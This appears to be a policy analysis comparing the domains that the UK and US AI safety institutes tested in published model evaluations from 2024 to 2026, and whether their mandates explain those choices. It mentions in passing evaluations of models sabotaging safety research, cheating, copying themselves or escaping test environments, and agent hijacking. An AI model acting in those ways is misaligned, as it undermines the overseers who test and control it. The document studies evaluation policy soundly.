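- In safeguards, the 2024 requests ranged widely. From its private set on criminal activity, UK AISI used 19 requests on suicide, self-harm or harm to others, 19 on illegal buying and selling, and eight on fraud and identity theft. In 2026, CAISI covered only cyber and biology.
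- In biology, the 2024 scores compared the model's research skills with those of PhD-level biologists. The 2026 results show how readily the model answered sensitive questions.

Only the cyber evaluations measure much the same thing in both years. The software and safeguards evaluations each partly overlap between the two years. The biology evaluations overlap only in the refusals that the 2024 report included under safeguards.

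The biology results from 2024 and 2026 can't go on the same chart because the 2024 scores measure skill and the 2026 rates measure willingness to answer sensitive requests. A model that knew a great deal of biology but refused every sensitive request would do well on the first measure and get zero on the second. Despite their labels, the results don't form a continuous record of models' biological ability from 2024 to 2026, because the last score for that ability in these reports is o1's.

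### Domains missing from every report

No report in the table has results on nuclear or radiological weapons.

Chemical risk is nearly absent too. None of these reports treats it as a separate domain, though the jailbreak tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet include it in a category with biological weapons and drugs, and the general science tests include some chemistry. AISI tested chemistry and biology together in April 2024 but did not name the models.

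The best recent evidence on chemistry is DualChem, a benchmark Scale AI built with the American centre. According to FedScoop, models generally got about half of its questions right, and the best got about 67%. They also answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. DualChem measures both skill and willingness to answer, which the biology tests of 2026 did not. Its results would fill an empty column if a government had published them.

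Persuasion is also missing from the reports. CAISI's political tests recorded which claims a model made, not whether those claims changed anyone's mind. UK AISI has studied influence on people separately, under the heading "Human Influence". Its large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. It has also studied how people use chatbots to find political information, and found that the wording of a user's message affects how much a model flatters them. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests, in text and speech across five languages, whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. None of this work is a government assessment of how persuasive a particular new model is.

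No report in the table gives a model's score on the UK AISI benchmarks that test whether agents can copy themselves to other machines or break out of a test environment.

None of the reports include results on harm to children. In December 2025 AISI described its work with government and outside experts to prevent people from creating and spreading AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but this description is not a test result for any model. The reports also don't examine how models treat children who use them.

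Fraud is a partial exception, because one report tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight fraud requests and included fraud in some of its agent tasks. UK AISI later developed a broader method for measuring how models could assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

The hijacking tests involve privacy when an attacker tries to steal login details. But the table has no results on the more ordinary case of an agent passing private data to the wrong person without an attack. The international network's 2025 exercise and the later study by Singapore and South Korea did test this.

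None of the 16 reports covers discrimination, such as treating job applicants differently because of their sex or ethnic origin. The topic is also absent from the titles and summaries on AISI's list of posts, which runs from February 2024 to late October 2026 and includes subjects unrelated to weapons, such as flattery and productivity at work.

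## What the choice of domains shows about each evaluator's mission

Britain and the United States gave their institutes different missions, set out in official documents called mandates. The domains an institute tests follow its mandate in some cases but not in others, so they are not always a sign of what its government cares about. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for Communist Party narratives, and UK AISI tests for sabotage. Inferring from these tests that the US government worries about Chinese influence, or that the British government worries about losing control of AI, assumes that the domains follow the mandates.

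### The British documents

When it founded UK AISI, the UK government gave it a broad mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In its approach to evaluations of February 2024, AISI turned this into four areas for tests before release:

- Misuse, starting with chemistry, biology and cyber.
- Societal impacts, meaning the direct effects of AI on individuals and society.
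- Autonomous systems, meaning models that act online with little supervision. This included whether they could copy themselves, deceive people or create more capable models.
- Safeguards.

The institute said it chose areas where the risks were significant and plausible, and where it had the expertise or could find a partner who did. Its first list therefore reflected its available methods as well as its mission.

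In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. Loss of control stayed within its remit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He had also told them to test models from any country, open or closed. Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

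The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Safeguards moved to a separate programme of research on solutions. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. The agenda gives no details of the institute's work on dual-use science. It includes plans for cyber ranges and for tests of whether models would sabotage research, and both kinds of test appeared in model reports within a year.

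### The American documents

In his national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, President Biden made US AISI responsible for unclassified testing and left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. He gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to cover four abilities: helping with offensive cyber operations, speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously, and automating the development of other models that could do these things. US AISI's safety testing in general was also to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate".

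The fourth ability closely matches one of the institutes' reasons for testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AI development, which was that a general-purpose model might help someone build a more dangerous specialised one. The memorandum can't have caused their choice, because they tested the model before its release, which came two days before Biden signed. Officials probably wrote down concerns that the testers already shared.

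When Howard Lutnick turned US AISI into CAISI in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biology and chemical weapons, in a list that no longer included autonomy. CAISI would also assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would look for security flaws, backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

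President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes most of these tasks and adds an instruction to study how closely Chinese models agree with party talking points. Under the plan, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI would also lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, including nuclear and radiological weapons. It would work with the models' developers and draw on other agencies' expertise.

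| Area | UK AISI, 2024 | UK AISI, 2025 | US AISI, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | Not named | Not named | Excluded | With other agencies |
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Safeguards and security flaws | Yes | Yes | Guidance on testing them | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Ruled out | "As appropriate" | Not named |
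| Political content and free expression | Not named | Ruled out | "As appropriate" | Chinese models |
| AI's influence on people | Yes | Yes | Not named | Foreign influence |
| How widely people use AI | Yes | Yes | Not named | Foreign AI |

### What each explanation predicts

If domains follow mandates, a report should cover what the mandate names, the list of domains should stay the same for as long as the mandate does, and institutes with different mandates should test different things. Four other explanations make different predictions:

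- **Ready-made tests.** Institutes cover the domains for which they already have tasks that a computer can score. Domains should come and go with the benchmarks, and subjects that need human participants should be missing even when the mandate names them.
- **Access to the model.** Testers are limited by the time they get, the version they get and the machines it runs on. They should cover fewer domains when a developer lends them a model for a short time or hosts it on its own servers, and more when they can download it.
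- **Division of labour.** A domain is missing because another agency has the job.
- **Selection before publication.** Institutes test more than they publish. Traces of the missing tests should turn up elsewhere, for example in system cards.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and some are written into the mandates. Biden's memorandum set out a division of labour, and AISI's 2024 approach tied its scope to its expertise. Some gaps fit one explanation much better than the rest. Persuasion has been part of the British mandate since 2024 but appears in no model report, which would make sense if the availability of ready-made tests were decisive, because measuring persuasion requires human participants. The gap on nuclear risk fits the division of labour. Four comparisons allow a closer test, because only some of the possible causes differed in each. Three compare an earlier report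 with a later one, and the fourth compares the two institutes that assessed Kimi K3 together.

### November to December 2024: the same mandate, a shorter list

The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered safeguards, but the one on o1, published 29 days later, did not. The difference does not seem to reflect a change in either institute's mission. Biden had signed the national security memorandum before either report came out, and Britain did not rename its institute the AI Security Institute until about two months after the second. The new American taskforce on AI and national security gave US AISI more partners but did not change its job. The British institute had named safeguards among its test areas on 13 November, before both reports.

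The American mandate was broad enough to allow either report's list of domains, so it can't explain why the reports differ. The four abilities that US AISI had to test did not include safeguards, which the memorandum covers mainly as a subject for guidance to developers. The British mandate did include safeguards.

A lack of ready-made tests doesn't explain the absence of safeguard testing either, because the institutes had used three sets of harmful requests only weeks earlier. No other agency is known to have taken over the subject. Limited access is a better explanation, because the version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the protective measures planned for the public release. Readers would have learned little about the product from a test of that version's safeguards. Repairing the tool-calling problems also took time in a short exercise. The institutes may have tested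 the safeguards and withheld the results, but there is no public evidence of this.

### 2024 to 2025: a new mandate, a new subject and a new list

This comparison gives the best support for the claim that domains follow mandates. The American mandate changed at least three times between the o1 and DeepSeek reports: President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Lutnick created CAISI, and the Action Plan followed. CAISI presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a response to the plan, which had appeared ten weeks earlier. Most of the evaluation's new domains correspond to items in the June statement or the plan. Downloads correspond to the adoption of foreign AI, party narratives to malign influence, and agent hijacking to security flaws.

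The rival explanations account for only part of the choice of domains. The American institute was already working on agent hijacking before it became CAISI, so it may have included that domain as much because it had tests ready as because of its new mandate. But CAISI had to assemble questions and flag narratives for the political domain, and it had little reason to do that without an instruction.

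CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking the company partly because they were downloadable. But OpenAI's gpt-oss was also downloadable, and CAISI used it only as a reference model, so access doesn't explain why CAISI chose the Chinese models as the subject of its evaluation.

DeepSeek's success is a more serious complication. No Chinese open model had attracted comparable attention in 2024, and a government with the old mandate might also have wanted to examine R1 after its release in January 2025. Kyle mentioned DeepSeek in the Munich speech in which he announced that UK AISI would test models from any country. Both governments became more interested in foreign models within months, under quite different mandates, but their publications still differed. UK AISI's only report on named models that year was about whether American models sabotage safety research, although DeepSeek's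 models were just as easy to download in the UK. Kyle said the results of the wider testing would stay private, which could explain the difference, so even this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the mandate.

The claim fails most clearly for biology. The June statement and the Action Plan both named it, but the American reports no longer included the biology capability tests that appeared in 2024. A division of labour between agencies may explain this. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden had ordered a roadmap for classified tests of chemical and biological threats within 210 days and a pilot project at the Department of Energy within 270 days, by July 2025. It is not known whether the agencies carried out these orders, but if they did, some of the work may have moved out of public view.

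The disappearance of autonomy from American evaluations fits the mandate better. US AISI's list included autonomy, but the examples in the June statement did not, and no later American report includes an alignment evaluation or a score for AI research. Autonomy stayed in the British mandate, and UK AISI later published results on sabotage, cheating and unsanctioned attacks. The American government had not abandoned the subject altogether, since under the Action Plan CAISI would help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

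### 2025 to 2026: the same task without the censorship tests

CAISI last published political results in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Its report on V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, had none. No change to its task was announced between those dates. NIST's list of the centre's work from early 2026 includes an agreement to help evaluate AI that the federal government might buy, an initiative on secure AI agents and several papers on methods, but nothing that withdrew the instruction about Chinese models. The executive order on classified cyber testing and the reported pause in publication both came in June, too late to explain why the political tests first disappeared.

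The Action Plan calls for such evaluations only "as appropriate", so CAISI was free to leave them out, but that doesn't explain why it did. CAISI had just expanded its question set and could download V4 Pro's weights, as it had done with DeepSeek's earlier models. No other agency is known to have taken on the subject. CAISI or its superiors therefore most likely decided to stop either running the political tests or publishing the results. The reason may have been practical, since CAISI was small and had new duties, and grading political answers in several languages takes work.

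Giving a subject to one agency evidently doesn't always remove it from another's reports. The June order made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for measuring models' cyber capabilities, but all three of CAISI's later reports covered cyber, and the last two covered little else. The three agencies' process is classified, however, so CAISI's public reports don't duplicate it.

Tracking changes in official documents also has limits. A department's statement and a presidential plan set CAISI's task, and the executive can change both without Congress's approval. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Informal changes are even harder to trace. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported the staff's informal link to the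 White House only in November, seven weeks after CAISI's last model report. Such a link could change what the centre tests without any change to its published mandate.

### July 2026: two mandates, one report

UK AISI's mission is to avoid surprises from AI in general, while CAISI has orders to study foreign competitors. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 falls within both mandates, neither of which changed that month. Kyle's 2025 instruction covered Chinese models like this one, and both mandates include cyber.

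Both institutes' mandates also cover biological and chemical misuse, but the assessment has no results on either, so the mandates don't explain why the institutes chose cyber. The institutes attributed their narrow selection of tests to how Kimi K3 was hosted, which supports the explanation that access limited their choice. It probably also mattered that both already had automated cyber tasks they had used on other models. A reluctance to publish on biology would also have kept those results out of the assessment.

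Both institutes may also have been responding to changes in the models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made unusually large advances in cyber. AISI had written in 2024 that it would adjust its scope to "the most salient risks", and an institute with a mission to avoid surprise has good reason to look where abilities are changing fastest. This is a looser version of the claim that domains follow mandates. It explains the sudden concentration on cyber in 2026 better than any fixed list of domains does, but it is hard to disprove because almost any choice of domain could count as a response to the most salient risk.

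The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that an evaluator can change what it publishes without changing its task. In February 2025 Kyle said that Britain couldn't publicly discuss the results of testing models from all countries. In July 2026 UK AISI published two assessments of Chinese models. Either the publication policy had changed or Kyle's remark had never applied to every result.

### Are CAISI's reports industrial policy or security work?

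The American mandate thus explains whose models CAISI reports on better than it explains the choice of domains. Observers disagree about why CAISI chose those models. Some see the reports as industrial policy (government action to help domestic companies), and others see them as security work.

Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the change from US AISI to CAISI replaced a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risk and public accountability with one that put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Lutnick's language supports this interpretation. He announced the DeepSeek evaluation by saying "American AI dominates", and the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Supporters of the policy have read it similarly. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the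 free-market think tank R Street, described beating China in AI as the administration's top priority.

Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the think tank R Street, treated the plan's evaluations as a way to find emerging threats such as flaws in models and new routes for cyber attacks. *Trump's AI Action Plan*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also welcomed government tests of Chinese models, which ChinaTalk had been evaluating since early 2023. But it questioned whether a government could declare a model objectively truthful without pursuing a social agenda of its own.

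The domains cover both security and commercial concerns. Agent hijacking is a security problem for anyone who gives a model access to their email, whoever built the model. Cost per task interests mainly buyers and competitors. Some of the results, such as those on V4 Pro's costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks, favoured Chinese models.

CAISI's choice of which models to report on is better evidence that it serves industrial policy than its results are. The Action Plan argues for testing frontier models on the grounds that American ones are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have. If so, reports on the best American models would be the most useful for security, but CAISI has published none, though it has certainly tested such models. A more innocent explanation is that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with American companies, which could withdraw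 their cooperation, whereas it had no cooperation from DeepSeek to lose. Even so, the public mainly sees CAISI's comparisons of the United States with China, which make the centre look more like an instrument of competition than its full programme might.

### Did the new name change Britain's testing?

British ministers presented the renaming of UK AISI as leaving its priorities unchanged. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities on which the team had "always focussed". Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, to the same effect. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted an objection from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. He said the government had explicitly cut bias from UK AISI's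 scope, and warned that this could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed, including some that UK AISI had earlier promised to tackle.

Birtwistle was right that AISI had worked on bias. In February 2024 it described its own test in which a language model gave career advice to imaginary teenagers. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. AISI chose this design because biased advice could affect a person's earnings. It planned to expand its work on societal impacts and still listed them among its testing priorities in October 2024, so "always" is wrong, at least for bias.

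Kyle's description fits the published model tests much better. AISI's April 2024 tests did not cover societal impacts, and neither joint report included tests for bias. The model reports had no results on bias before or after the renaming. The partnership with the Home Office had also begun before Kyle announced the joint team, since the ministry had helped write the criminal requests used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier.

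Much of the institute's research on society also continued after the government removed bias as a topic. AISI lists one post from before the renaming under "Human Influence" and four from after it. It added societal resilience as a research activity in 2025.

AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, instead interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the British government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of AI, and none of UK AISI's model reports includes a test of a model's usefulness to the armed forces. Closer ties with defence could make UK AISI more secretive, but it was already withholding its biology results in 2024, before it was renamed.

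The dispute is hard to settle because there is no public list of the tests UK AISI runs on each model. If it had been privately testing unreleased models for bias, the renaming may have ended those tests without any visible change in its reports. Kyle told the parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination, and the government's work on AI assurance. As he described them, neither involves testing new frontier models, so the career-advice test has no obvious replacement.
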